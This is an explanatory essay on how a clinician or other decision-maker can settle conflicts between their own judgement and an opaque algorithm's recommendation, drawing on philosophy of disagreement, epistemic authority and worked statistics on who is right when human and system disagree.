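# How to decide when your own judgement and an algorithm's recommendation conflict

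## The decision problem and the argument that it cannot be settled

A decision support system is a computer program that uses data about a case to produce an assessment for a person, who then decides what to do. Such programs have been around for decades. Hospitals use them to look for cancer in medical images, companies to rank job applicants, and courts to estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Many of the newer ones are *opaque*, meaning that users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between, and often the developers cannot either.

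An algorithm's recommendation creates a difficulty only when it conflicts with a person's own judgement and neither her reasons nor the recommendation settles the matter. She has to act on one of the two, and it is not obvious what could justify choosing either.

### The scan case

A clinician reads a scan and estimates a 30% probability that the patient has a disease. An algorithm estimates 80% from the same scan. The clinician must decide now whether to start treatment. She would withhold it if she relied on her own estimate and start it if she relied on the algorithm's.

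The system's *output* is whatever it delivers about the case. Here it is a probability, but it could also be a classification ("disease present") or a recommended action ("treat"). The form matters because a classification alone doesn't show whether the underlying probability was 51% or 99%.

*First-order reasons* are considerations that bear directly on the case, such as a shadow on the scan. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged those considerations. Examples include the fact that the clinician has been awake for twenty hours and the mere fact that a competent second reader reached a different number. Both may give the clinician reason to doubt her 30% estimate, though neither is about the patient's body. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, include higher-order evidence among the things disagreement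 can provide, although they write about teams that build AI systems rather than single decisions.

The clinician's reasons are *inconclusive*, meaning they favour her judgement but leave open that the opposite is correct. She *defers* if she acts on the output against her own judgement, and *overrides* the output if she acts on her own judgement against it. Philosophers sometimes mean more by deference. On one view, which Lange (2025) describes and rejects in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the output of a sufficiently reliable system replaces the user's own reasons. Lange instead treats the output as a contributory reason alongside the user's other reasons. A clinician who follows Lange can still defer in the first sense, if adding the 80% to everything else she knows leads her to treat a patient she would otherwise have left untreated.

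To *adjudicate* is to settle which of two conflicting judgements to act on, for a reason that does not presuppose either. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the clinician goes back to the scan, again takes the shadow for a harmless artefact, and concludes that the system's figure must be wrong. She has used her reading of the shadow to dismiss the output, and her reading of the shadow is the thing in dispute. It would be just as circular to take the 80% as proof that she misread the shadow. (A second look can of course turn up something new, and then she has a new reason and not just the old one twice.)

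The decision would be easy if the clinician noticed that someone had loaded another patient's scan into the system. She would then have a conclusive reason to set the output aside, because it would have no bearing on her patient. The mix-up would not show that her patient is healthy or make her 30% any better founded. But her reason would not depend on her reading of the shadow, since even someone who trusted the system completely would have to accept it, so she could override the output without begging the question.

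*The Deception of Certainty*, an article on physicians and opaque machine learning, questions how likely a physician is to face an output that contradicts her and that she cannot validate. Figures now exist for one system, though they cover only how often clinician and program conflict, not whether the clinician could validate the output. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) studied 854 patients from a trial of EchoGo Pro, a program that analyses ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress and reports a high or low risk of coronary artery disease. The program rejected 222 scans for poor image quality. Clinician and program agreed on 512 scans and conflicted on 113, about 18% of the scans on which both gave a verdict. In 36 of the conflicts, the clinician found no sign of disease and the program reported high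 risk, as in the scan case. In the other 77, the clinician found signs of disease and the program reported low risk.

These counts measure only agreement, so they don't show who was right in the 113. In some of the conflicts both may have been right, because the clinician and the program addressed slightly different questions. The clinician looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall under stress, while the program's "high risk" meant an artery narrowed by 70% or more.

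Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. Most often they said they would order more tests; others would ask a colleague or recheck the patient's records. On average, they wanted to be 65% confident in their own diagnosis before taking no further action when the tool reported disease they had not found, and 69% confident in the opposite situation. The clinician with the scan thinks there is a 70% chance of no disease, which is just above the first threshold. But the survey asked about AI tools in general, with no probabilities in their output, and it doesn't show what the threshold should be. In one of the two scenarios, the threshold also rose with the respondent's confidence in AI tools, by nearly eight percentage points for each step on a five-point scale.

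Ordering more tests is usually sensible, but the scan case deliberately excludes that option. The philosophical problem is how to decide when no more tests are available or there is no time for them.

### What is true and what to do

The clinician and the system disagree about the probability that the patient has the disease, but whether they also disagree about treatment depends on its benefits and harms. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treating has the higher expected value when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than the *action threshold*, H / (B + H).

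If B is four times H, the threshold is 20%. Both 30% and 80% are above it, so the clinician should treat on either number. If H is nine times B, the threshold is 90%, and she should withhold treatment on either number. She only needs to decide which number to trust if the threshold is between 30% and 80%. The scan case assumes that B and H are equal, which puts the threshold at 50%.

Two clinicians can agree that the probability of disease is 40% and still disagree about whether to treat, because one gives a missed disease four times as much weight as a needless treatment while the other weighs them equally. No further fact about the scan would resolve their disagreement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) also separates factual uncertainty from other conflicts. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting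 interests may call for negotiation.

Real conflicts tend to combine a dispute about probability with one about acceptable risk. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel complaint. The physician suspects the latter and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admitting the patient at once. The advice to admit also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the physician may be rejecting that judgement as much as the probability. If the system gave only the advice, she could not tell which of the two she was rejecting. Pozzi and Jongsma conclude that it is a mistake to assume one side is right and the other wrong in every such conflict, since medical decisions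 are rarely about facts alone. They have a point about hospitals, but the scan case avoids this problem by fixing the threshold in advance, which leaves only a dispute over a probability.

### The argument

There is an argument that even this stripped-down dispute has no principled resolution. What follows is a reconstruction, in four steps:

1. The clinician's reasons leave open that the output is right.
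2. To adjudicate, she must compare either the reliability of the two sources on this case or the reasons behind their judgements.
3. An opaque system lets her do neither.
4. So any choice between the two judgements is arbitrary.

Here, the "right" probability is the better one to act on, given the evidence available at the time. The patient either has the disease or does not, and finding that the patient is healthy would refute neither an estimate of 30% nor one of 80%.

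Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, come close to this argument. In their central case, Herbert, a human resources manager, counts an applicant named April among the best three for a post. His grounds, such as her grades and work experience, are good but inconclusive. His company's hiring system leaves her out of its top three without explanation. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases. For all he can tell, the output may reflect a bias against Black women like April, or a real pattern he has missed, namely that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

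Since Herbert cannot distinguish these two situations, Baum and colleagues argue that either keeping April in the running or excluding her would be arbitrary. They conclude that he is not directly morally responsible for his decision, because he does not know whether following the output would wrong April or whether ignoring it would harm his company.

So the paper contains the first step and something like the last, but how much of the rest it supports is a separate question. By inconclusive reasons, Baum and colleagues mean reasons "weak enough that he may reasonably question his own judgment" once the system has contradicted him. Step 1 requires less than this, because a clinician can admit that an output might be right and still have no reason to rethink, for instance if the system is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Baum and colleagues build into their case the assumption that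 the output deserves consideration. The reconstruction needs the same assumption, or it will also apply to worthless systems.

In the main text, the authors consider only reasons, arguing that Herbert cannot weigh his own against the system's and so cannot tell whose are better. In a footnote, they concede that track records will sometimes let a person decide non-arbitrarily, but reply that in many situations the two records are equally good or bad, or are hard to establish, as with picking the best applicant. This reply supports a claim about many conflicts, but not the unqualified "neither" of step 3. They also believe that a suitable explanation of the output would let Herbert resolve the conflict, so the arbitrariness they describe is a problem with unexplained outputs, not with algorithms as such.

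Herbert's problem is also messier than the clinician's. Baum and colleagues distinguish a disagreement of fact from a disagreement of relation, in which both sides accept the same facts but weigh them differently or take them to count in opposite directions. Whether April would leave soon is a question of fact, though the answer is uncertain. How much that should count against her depends on what the company wants, and comparing the accuracy of Herbert and the system would not settle it.

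### Where the argument is open to attack

Attacking step 1 would achieve little, because it only specifies which cases are under discussion. Those cases matter because a system can improve a person's decisions only where she has room to change her mind. As Baum and colleagues observe, an output makes no difference to her decision if it matches her judgement or if she has conclusive reasons for that judgement.

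The claim that the clinician must compare either reliability or reasons is appealing because people settle disagreements with each other this way. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that two equally experienced physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and may detect each other's errors, whereas it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries. But comparing reliability or reasons may not be her only option. She may know something about the patient that nobody gave the system. She may also not have to choose between 30% and 80%, and some philosophers of disagreement think she should move to a number in between.

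People can count how often an opaque system has been wrong without knowing how it works, which counts against the claim that opacity blocks both comparisons. The defender's best reply is that the overall count may not show how reliable the system is "on this case". In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, gives the example of someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. She has only an opaque classifier's percentage for its being a dog and not a wolf. The classifier has a high reported success rate, but it achieved that rate on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it relies on the snow. The rate is genuine, but it is a poor guide to the classifier's reliability on a photograph with a different background, and she has no way of knowing that.

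The evidence about reasons is weaker than step 3 needs. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* claims only that interpretability tools, programs that explain an output after the fact, *might* not be able to resolve a conflict between physician and system. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* adds that a fluent explanation can leave out factors that influenced the answer. These points justify caution about explanations but don't show that the comparison is impossible.

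Even if all three premises hold, "arbitrary" can mean that the clinician cannot tell which judgement is right, or that she has no reason to favour one over the other. The first does not imply the second. Someone about to draw a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones cannot tell which colour she will get, but she has good reason to bet on white. Likewise, Herbert cannot tell his two situations apart, but it does not follow that they are equally probable. The argument establishes the second, stronger sense only if the clinician has no reason to think one judgement more likely to be right than the other, and it remains open whether the system's opacity is enough to show that.

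## Whether an algorithm can count as a peer, a superior or an authority

When two doctors read the same scan differently, people usually ask who the doctors are. A consultant's reading counts for more than a student's, and two consultants' readings count about equally. If the clinician could place the system on this scale, she would have a reason to choose between 30% and 80% that did not depend on her view of the shadow.

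Philosophers call a source an *epistemic peer* if it is as good as you are on the question, and a *superior* if it is better ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief). An *authority*, in the strong sense, is a source whose judgement ought to replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. "As good as you are" is ambiguous, so an algorithm can be a peer in one sense and not in another.

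### Two definitions of a peer

Under the definition associated with the philosophers Thomas Kelly and David Christensen, two people are peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, which includes being equally intelligent and unbiased. Under Adam Elga's definition, a person counts someone as a peer if she thinks, before looking at the disputed case, that the two of them would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. This definition doesn't require equal evidence or ability.

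Among colleagues the two definitions mostly pick out the same people, because similar training and evidence tend to produce similar accuracy. But a person and a machine can meet one definition without meeting the other. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a system called PE-TER that recommends treatments for blood clots in the lung. It performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot and a history of bleeding from the gut. PE-TER recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the experienced Dr Parker would give no treatment and watch the patient closely.

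PE-TER compares the patient's data with the outcomes of similar patients. Dr Parker has listened to the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. They work from different evidence and are prone to different mistakes, and as Pozzi and colleagues point out, terms like "intelligence" and "freedom from bias" hardly apply to a program in the first place. So PE-TER is not Dr Parker's peer in Kelly's sense. It can still be her peer in Elga's sense, if she expects it to be right as often as she is when they conflict. (It is not entirely clear what "right" means for a treatment recommendation, and Pozzi and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for that reason. A probability of disease is easier to score.)

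Elga's definition is more useful to someone who has to act. The clinician wants to know which estimate is likely to be more accurate, and shared evidence and equal intelligence matter to her only because they help her judge this. She can guess how good a new colleague is from the colleague's training, before seeing any results, but with an algorithm she has much less to go on besides its results.

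### Whether a peer must be able to defend its judgement

Murcia Carbonell (2024), in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?* ("Is doxastic artificial intelligence an epistemic peer?"), argues that results are not enough to make an AI system a peer. "Doxastic" systems produce output in the form of a belief, such as a diagnosis or the best route to a destination. His example is Javier, an experienced taxi driver who compares his own route to the airport with the one Google Maps suggests.

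Murcia Carbonell thinks Maps can match Javier's evidence, since Javier could find out about the traffic by listening to the news or ringing another driver. He thinks it can also match Javier's ability, if Javier judges it by its routes and not by how it produces them. But he also requires full disclosure, meaning that each side lays out the evidence and arguments behind its conclusion. Maps fails this third condition because nobody can trace how it got from its data to the route. He also argues that Maps doesn't understand its own output and doesn't really assert anything, because asserting something means committing to it and being ready to defend it. He concludes that such a system is neither a peer nor an authority. The review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a similar argument, that an algorithm can never be an equal "sparring partner" for a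 physician.

Not everyone accepts the disclosure condition. Murcia Carbonell himself cites the view that two people can recognise each other as peers without exchanging reasons, although they need to exchange them to have a full disagreement. Human experts often fail the condition too. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* gives the example of a radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance but cannot explain what the judgement is based on. The article argues that in clinical diagnosis a colleague's opacity still differs from a program's, partly because one can question a colleague and hold her to account.

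When a source can't defend its judgement, a clinician can learn less from disagreeing with it, and its errors are harder to find. But this doesn't by itself make the judgement less likely to be correct, and Elga's definition of a peer depends only on that likelihood. Suppose a colleague reads a scan, writes "80%" on the chart and boards a long flight. She left no arguments and can't defend the figure now, but the clinician would still be foolish to ignore it if she is usually right.

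### The case for treating accurate systems as superior

If a system's results can make it a peer, better results should make it a superior. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a clinician would then be obliged to follow it. They compare the clinician to a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MR image. He should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. By the same reasoning, if an AI system outperforms the specialist in all these respects, the specialist should align her verdicts with the system's.

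The obligation is only *prima facie*, meaning other considerations can outweigh it. Bjerring and Busch mention practical know-how that cannot be programmed, and a possible right of patients to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Their main thesis is that a doctor who honours this obligation comes into conflict with patient-centred medicine, because she cannot share with the patient an understanding she doesn't have. They do not recommend that doctors hand over their decisions.

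The argument is hard to fault if its assumption is granted, but the assumption is very demanding. Bjerring and Busch assume that the system has more information than even expert humans, which excludes any case where the clinician knows something the system does not. They acknowledge that in one study of retinal scans, the gap between the program and the clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians could use the patient histories and notes they normally have. The general practitioner in their example is also unsure of his reading, whereas a clinician who disagrees with the system has reached her own judgement. None of this matters if the system really is superior in every respect, but a clinician who is trying to find out whether it is has good reason to consider these differences.

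Pozzi and colleagues think it is too hasty to infer expert status from performance. They argue that the literature often inflates claims about AI outperforming doctors, and that performance figures leave out what clinicians learn from long experience and from listening to patients. These objections challenge the argument's application to today's hospitals but do not refute its conditional claim.

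In their 2020 article on medical machine learning, Grote and Berens begin with a case in which the clinician and the algorithm are closer to equals. A dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, and she must decide how much weight to give the algorithm's. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether he would be right to be annoyed because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis. They suggest that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts.

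Pozzi and colleagues therefore class them among the defenders of deference, which is a bit unfair. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, the same article also concludes that the dermatologist has hardly any evidence for settling the conflict. That conclusion is closer to the sceptical argument about arbitrary choices than to an endorsement of the algorithm. The point about training is also weaker than it looks. If the dermatologist knows that several experts labelled the training images, she knows where the algorithm's standards came from, but not how well it applies them to her patient. Comparing her confidence with the algorithm's won't settle the conflict either, because neural networks often report more confidence than their accuracy warrants, and people's stated confidence has problems too.

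### Whether an expert must understand

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's intellectual abilities, and hold that expertise requires understanding, along with abilities that AI systems do not manifest. But if a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any obligation would then be to trust the hybrid, not the machine.

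The advice to trust the hybrid is odd when its two parts, the clinician and the system, disagree. One estimate is 30% and the other is 80%. Unless successfully making a system part of one's thinking already includes a way to settle such conflicts, the advice leaves the clinician with the same two numbers.

One could also argue that a system can be an authority without being an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, say that people who compare AI to experts are not trying to show that AI *is* an expert, only that it can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Few doctors would overrule a good thermometer because a patient's forehead felt cool, even though the thermometer understands nothing about fever.

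Understanding does have a practical use. Something that understands its task has some chance of noticing when conditions have changed and its usual methods no longer work. A nurse taking a temperature by hand would notice that the patient had just been holding an ice pack to his head, while a thermometer would give a low reading. A clinician who relies on a system that lacks understanding has to watch for such changes herself.

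### Lange's conditions for deference

Lange starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority. A source is an authority for a person if it is in a substantially better position than she is to reach some goal in a domain, such as true beliefs about heart disease, if it is able and prepared to help her reach that goal, and if she correctly believes this about it. An authority in this sense is a superior that someone has recognised as one. This is weaker than a definition on which the source's judgement must replace the person's own reasons. It also doesn't require the source to understand anything, and Lange thinks some AI systems could satisfy it.

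On Lange's account, the user of such a system defers by default. She withholds or reconsiders her deference if one of four things is true:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the domain for which the system has a validation.
- *Reliability undermining*: there is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
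- *Novel evidence*: she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

To qualify as an authority, a system must at least show sustained accuracy in its domain, have a mechanism for ongoing reliability checks, and give users a way to detect when one of the four exceptions applies. Lange expects few current systems to meet these requirements easily, though he says that narrowly focused medical imaging programs can come close after rigorous clinical validation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) sets a broader standard for AI agents as sources of knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

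In the scan case, suppose the system meets Lange's requirements, developers validated it on scans like this one, and there is no known bias. Suppose also that no third party has looked at the scan and the clinician has no information beyond it. None of the exceptions applies, so she defers and treats. She doesn't first need to decide whether the shadow is an artefact.

The answer depends on how she reads two of the exceptions. If she is about as reliable as the system, her own dissent looks like a conflicting authority, so she should not defer. But if the system is not substantially better than her, it was never an authority for her. On either reading, the account gives advice about superiors but little help to someone in conflict with a peer.

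The "novel evidence" exception is harder to apply, because the clinician can't tell whether an opaque system took the shadow into account. If she may suppose that it plausibly missed the shadow whenever it disagrees with her, she will never have to defer. If the exception covers only facts she knows the system wasn't given, it is much more useful, but it doesn't help her in the scan case.

### The pre-emption argument

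*Pre-emption* means replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgement. Lange rejects it, though some other philosophers defend it. According to Arnon Keren, whose definition Pozzi and colleagues quote, when someone with authority expresses a belief, others gain both a reason to share it and a reason to disregard their other evidence on the question. The clinician would then disregard the shadow instead of weighing it against the 80%.

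The main argument for this view comes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, and Lange calls it the track-record argument. Its steps, for questions with a yes-or-no answer, are roughly these:

1. The authority is right more often than the clinician on questions of this kind.
2. If she always adopts its judgement, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she weighs her own reasons against its judgement, she will either end up agreeing with it anyway or sometimes go against it.
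4. When she goes against it, she is more likely to be wrong than right.
5. So weighing her own reasons will either make no difference or make her right less often.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system and the clinician are both right on 75 out of 100 scans and both wrong on 5. Only the system is right on another 15, and only the clinician is right on the remaining 5. The system is then right on 90 scans and the clinician on 80. If she always follows the system, she is also right on 90. If she goes halfway and tosses a coin in each of the 20 conflicts, she can expect to be right on 85, five fewer than if she always follows the system.

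Step 4 is the weak one. It is true of the average conflict, since the system is right in 15 of the 20, but she doesn't have to override at random. Suppose she overrides only in six conflicts where her reasons are unusually strong, and she is right in four of them. She is then right on 92 scans, more than the system on its own. The argument therefore shows that a less accurate person should not override unless she can tell her good overrides from her bad ones. Whether people can do that is an empirical question, and many wrongly believe they can.

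Even if she has no such talent, discarding her own judgement completely can lead to the wrong treatment, because treatment depends on how probable the disease is. The system is right on 90% of all scans but on only 75% of the ones where she disagrees with it, because her disagreement is a sign that the scan is hard. Suppose the system is equally reliable whichever answer it gives, the action threshold is 80%, and the system reports disease where she sees none. If she discards her judgement, she will put the probability of disease at 90% and treat. If she keeps it as evidence, she will put the probability at 75% and withhold treatment. The steps above concern only how often her yes-or-no answer is correct, which complete replacement does not reduce here.

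The same applies to the original 80%. Even if 80% of the patients the system rates at 80% have the disease, the proportion may be lower among those of them whom a competent clinician rates at 30%.

Keren would probably not extend pre-emption to opaque systems. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, he holds that only persons who respond to reasons can give others a reason to disregard their own evidence. But the track-record argument doesn't depend on that condition, so if it works for people, it works for anything that is right more often. Someone who insists on the condition needs a different argument for pre-emption, one based on trust between persons, and that argument won't support replacing a clinician's reasons with an algorithm's output.

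*The Deception of Certainty* also describes the conflict as a stalemate, because the physician has reasons and the system has only its accuracy, which are different kinds of justification. But they are easier to compare than this suggests, because a physician's reasons have a success rate too. One can count how often she has been right when she judged a shadow like this to be an artefact.

Pre-emption is most plausible for people who know very little about the question. The chapter *Facing Epistemic Authorities* lists distrust of experts and conspiracy thinking among the symptoms of a "post-truth" condition, and traces them partly to the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction. A layperson is unlikely to improve on an immunologist's judgement by weighing it against his own theory of vaccines. The clinician, by contrast, is trained to read scans, so her own reasons carry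 real information.

### Absurd errors

Lange reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that pre-emption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. Once they have learned to replace their own reasons with a misguided authority's judgement, they have little basis for reassessing it. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because a program shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert people that it is misguided.

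The same difficulty can arise with a single recommendation. Suppose a reliable dosing program recommends a thousand times the usual dose of a drug because someone entered grams instead of milligrams. Any pharmacist would refuse to dispense it. But if a pharmacist has replaced all her own reasons about the dose with the program's recommendation, she has also set aside her knowledge of what a normal dose is, and it is hard to see how she could notice the error.

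A defender of pre-emption can reply that authority replaces a person's own reasons about the question, but not her reasons for trusting or doubting the source. The pharmacist may not argue with the program about the right dose, but she may still ask whether it is working, and an absurd recommendation is strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand comes from a malfunction or typing error, and one in ten of those is this extreme, while a properly working program produces one this extreme only once in a million. Then the odds are about a hundred to one that something has gone wrong.

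The reply succeeds with these numbers, so the pharmacist should refuse the dose. It also explains why catching an absurd error is so different from winning an ordinary disagreement. A system's estimate 50 percentage points above the clinician's is not absurd. Suppose a working system produces a gap that large on one scan in twenty and a malfunctioning one on one scan in four. If one system in a thousand is malfunctioning, as before, seeing the gap raises the probability of a malfunction from 0.1% to about 0.5%, which tells the clinician almost nothing about whether her system is broken.

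A defender who gives this reply has to let the pharmacist's own knowledge count as evidence about the program, because she can recognise the dose as absurd only by comparing it with what she knows about the drug. Absurdity is also a matter of degree. Ten times the usual dose is suspicious, and double the usual dose is slightly suspicious. There is no obvious point at which her knowledge should stop counting, so the defender ends up close to Lange's position, in which the output carries great weight but never all of it.

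### What the labels settle in a single case

If the clinician has good grounds to regard the system as her superior in conflicts like this one, and nothing else to go on, she has a reason to favour its judgement. That reason doesn't depend on 80% being correct, so acting on it would not be arbitrary. But that doesn't mean she should adopt 80% as her own estimate, because the true proportion for scans like hers could be, say, 60%, which would still be above her threshold of 50%.

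Calling the system a peer gives her less guidance. In Elga's sense, it means she cannot favour her own estimate just because it is hers, but it doesn't give her a number to act on. The "peer model" described in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the word in a weaker sense. Clinician and algorithm count as peers simply because they address the same task, and someone then has to balance their answers. The article leaves the exact procedure open, but one option it mentions is to add the two probability distributions and rescale the result, which would give 55% in the scan case.

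An algorithm that was an "authority" in the strong sense would settle the conflict at once, but the clinician would first have to establish that it deserved the title, which is most of the difficulty. Pozzi and colleagues would rather drop the notion of authority for both AI systems and clinicians. They point out that Dr Parker might respond to PE-TER by settling on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had proposed. The clinician with the scan has no such compromise.

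All these labels also depend on which cases one counts. Suppose the system and the clinician conflict on 20 scans out of 100 and each is right in ten of them, so that overall they look like peers. In ten of these conflicts only the system reports disease, and it is right in two. In the other ten only the clinician reports disease, and the system is right in eight. So when only the system reports disease, as in the conflict over the scan, the clinician is four times as likely to be right.

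She could narrow the class further, to patients of the same age or scans from the same machine. Each step makes the comparison more relevant to her patient but leaves fewer past cases to count. The narrowest class contains only the current scan, so it has no past cases.

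## Weighing the two judgements by their track records

To choose between their own judgement and the system's, the clinician needs to know which is usually right when the two disagree, not just how often each is right overall. Suppose the clinician errs on 15% of scans and the system on 10%. The system is right on 90% of all scans, but as in the pre-emption example, it can be right much less often on the disputed ones.

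### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose for now that both sources only answer yes or no. Let h be the share of cases on which the human errs, s the share on which the system errs, and c the share on which both err. If both err on a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them errs. The clinician alone errs on h − c of the cases, and the system alone on s − c. So the probability that the system is right, given a disagreement, is:

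P(system right | disagreement) = (h − c) / ((h − c) + (s − c))

If a clinician errs on 15% of scans and a system errs on 10%, and their errors are independent, both err on 1.5%. Out of 100 scans, only the clinician is wrong on 13.5 and only the system on 8.5. They disagree on those 22, and the system is right in 61% of them. If both err on 5% of scans, they disagree on 15 out of 100, and the system is right in ten of those, or 67%. If both err on 9%, they disagree on seven, and the system is right in six, or 86%.

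Each source's accuracy stayed the same across these three calculations. The two sources agree when they make the same error, so the more errors they share, the fewer conflicts there are and the larger the share of conflicts in which the more accurate source is right. With error rates of 15% and 10%, that share can be anything from 60% to 100%. If the error rates are equal, each source is right in 50% of conflicts, however many errors they share.

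Independent errors are probably the least realistic case, since some scans are hard for everyone. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested a program for detecting neck fractures on CT scans. The program was wrong on about 9% of all cases, but on 10 of the 25 cases where the first two radiologists disagreed.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap directly on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, answering by vote, were right on 62.5%, and a language model called Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the model was right on 15.5% of the questions and only the people on 12.7%. So where exactly one side was right, it was the model 55% of the time. Both were wrong on 22%, whereas independent errors would have produced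 about 13%. (Some questions had more than two possible answers, so the two sides could also disagree and both be wrong. The formula ignores those cases.)

The overlap also changed when people saw the model's suggestions before answering. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that the model got wrong. When they could choose from up to three answers proposed by the model, this fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues didn't design this comparison to isolate the effect of the help, so the drop may have other causes. Still, a clinician who wants to use a record of past conflicts should check whether the people in it judged before or after seeing the algorithm's output. She should also write down her own estimate before looking at the output.

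Guessing c from the accuracy figures is risky. On most of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), only the AI was right much more often than only the human was. But on one dataset, Hidden Agenda, their errors hardly overlapped, and the human and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the items.

### Which of the two reports the disease

The formula combines conflicts in which only the system reports disease with conflicts in which only the clinician does, and in real records the two kinds can differ a great deal. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, counted who was right whenever a reader and the program disagreed. Its counts give these percentages:

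| Readers | Conflicting readings | AI right overall | AI right when only the AI reported cancer | AI right when only the reader reported cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 55% | 67% | 20% |
| Senior residents | 380 | 63% | 72% | 28% |
| Junior residents | 838 | 67% | 73% | 37% |

When the program and a consultant disagreed in these readings, whichever of them reported cancer was usually right. The overall figure of 55% doesn't show this pattern, and makes the program look like the consultant's equal. The number of readings also somewhat overstates the evidence, because several readers looked at the same patients. For example, the 319 conflicts with consultants came from only 145 patients.

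*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* shows a similar pattern for X-rays. Radiologists could consult a program, and their final reading still differed from the program's in 144 of 1,143 cases. The program found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the program missed. The accuracy figures imply that in the other 50 conflicts, where there was no fracture, the radiologists were right 31 times and the program 19 times. So the program was right in 65% of the conflicts where only it reported a fracture and in 34% of those where only the radiologist did.

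Whether one should believe whoever reports the disease depends on how common the disease is. The Singapore study could have included a tenth as many cancers and the same number of healthy patients, with the readers and the program missing cancers and raising false alarms at the same rates. The 157 conflicts in which the program caught a cancer that a consultant missed would then have shrunk to about 16, while its 79 lone false alarms would have remained. The program would have been right in only 17% of the conflicts where it alone reported cancer, instead of 67%. A record of past conflicts is a good guide only if the disease was about as common in those cases as it is among patients like the current one.

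### Why two bare verdicts are not enough

There is a standard way to combine yes-or-no votes from sources with independent errors. Each vote gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the source's odds of being right, meaning its accuracy divided by its error rate. The system's weight is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2, and the clinician's is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. One adds the weights on each side, and the heavier side wins. (This assumes that each source is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, and that the disease is as likely as not before anyone votes.)

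If two clinicians with a weight of 1.7 each disagreed with the system, they would outvote it and have a 78% chance of being right. With only two voters who disagree, the heavier vote always wins, so the procedure reduces to following whichever voter is more reliable. The difference between the weights, about 0.46, corresponds to a 61% chance that the system is right, the same figure as the disagreement formula gave for independent errors.

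To do anything subtler, the clinician needs to know how confident at least one of the sources is about this case. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan et al., 2021) describes a way to combine a classifier's probabilities with a person's label for an image, given without a confidence rating. The method counts how often the person gives each label to each kind of image, then uses those counts to adjust the classifier's probabilities. The combination made fewer errors on average than the person or the classifier alone, and it could improve on the person's accuracy even when the classifier was the less accurate of the two.

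In the scan case, suppose the system gives an 80% probability of disease and the clinician says only "no disease". She is right about 85% of sick patients and 85% of healthy ones, so she is 0.15/0.85 times as likely to say this when the disease is present as when it is absent. Multiplying the system's odds of 80 to 20, or 4, by 0.15/0.85 gives odds of about 0.7, or a probability of 41%, so the decision should follow her answer. If the system had given 90%, the result would have been 61%, and the decision should follow the system. The clinician is less accurate overall than the system, but her answer should still be preferred when the system is only moderately confident.

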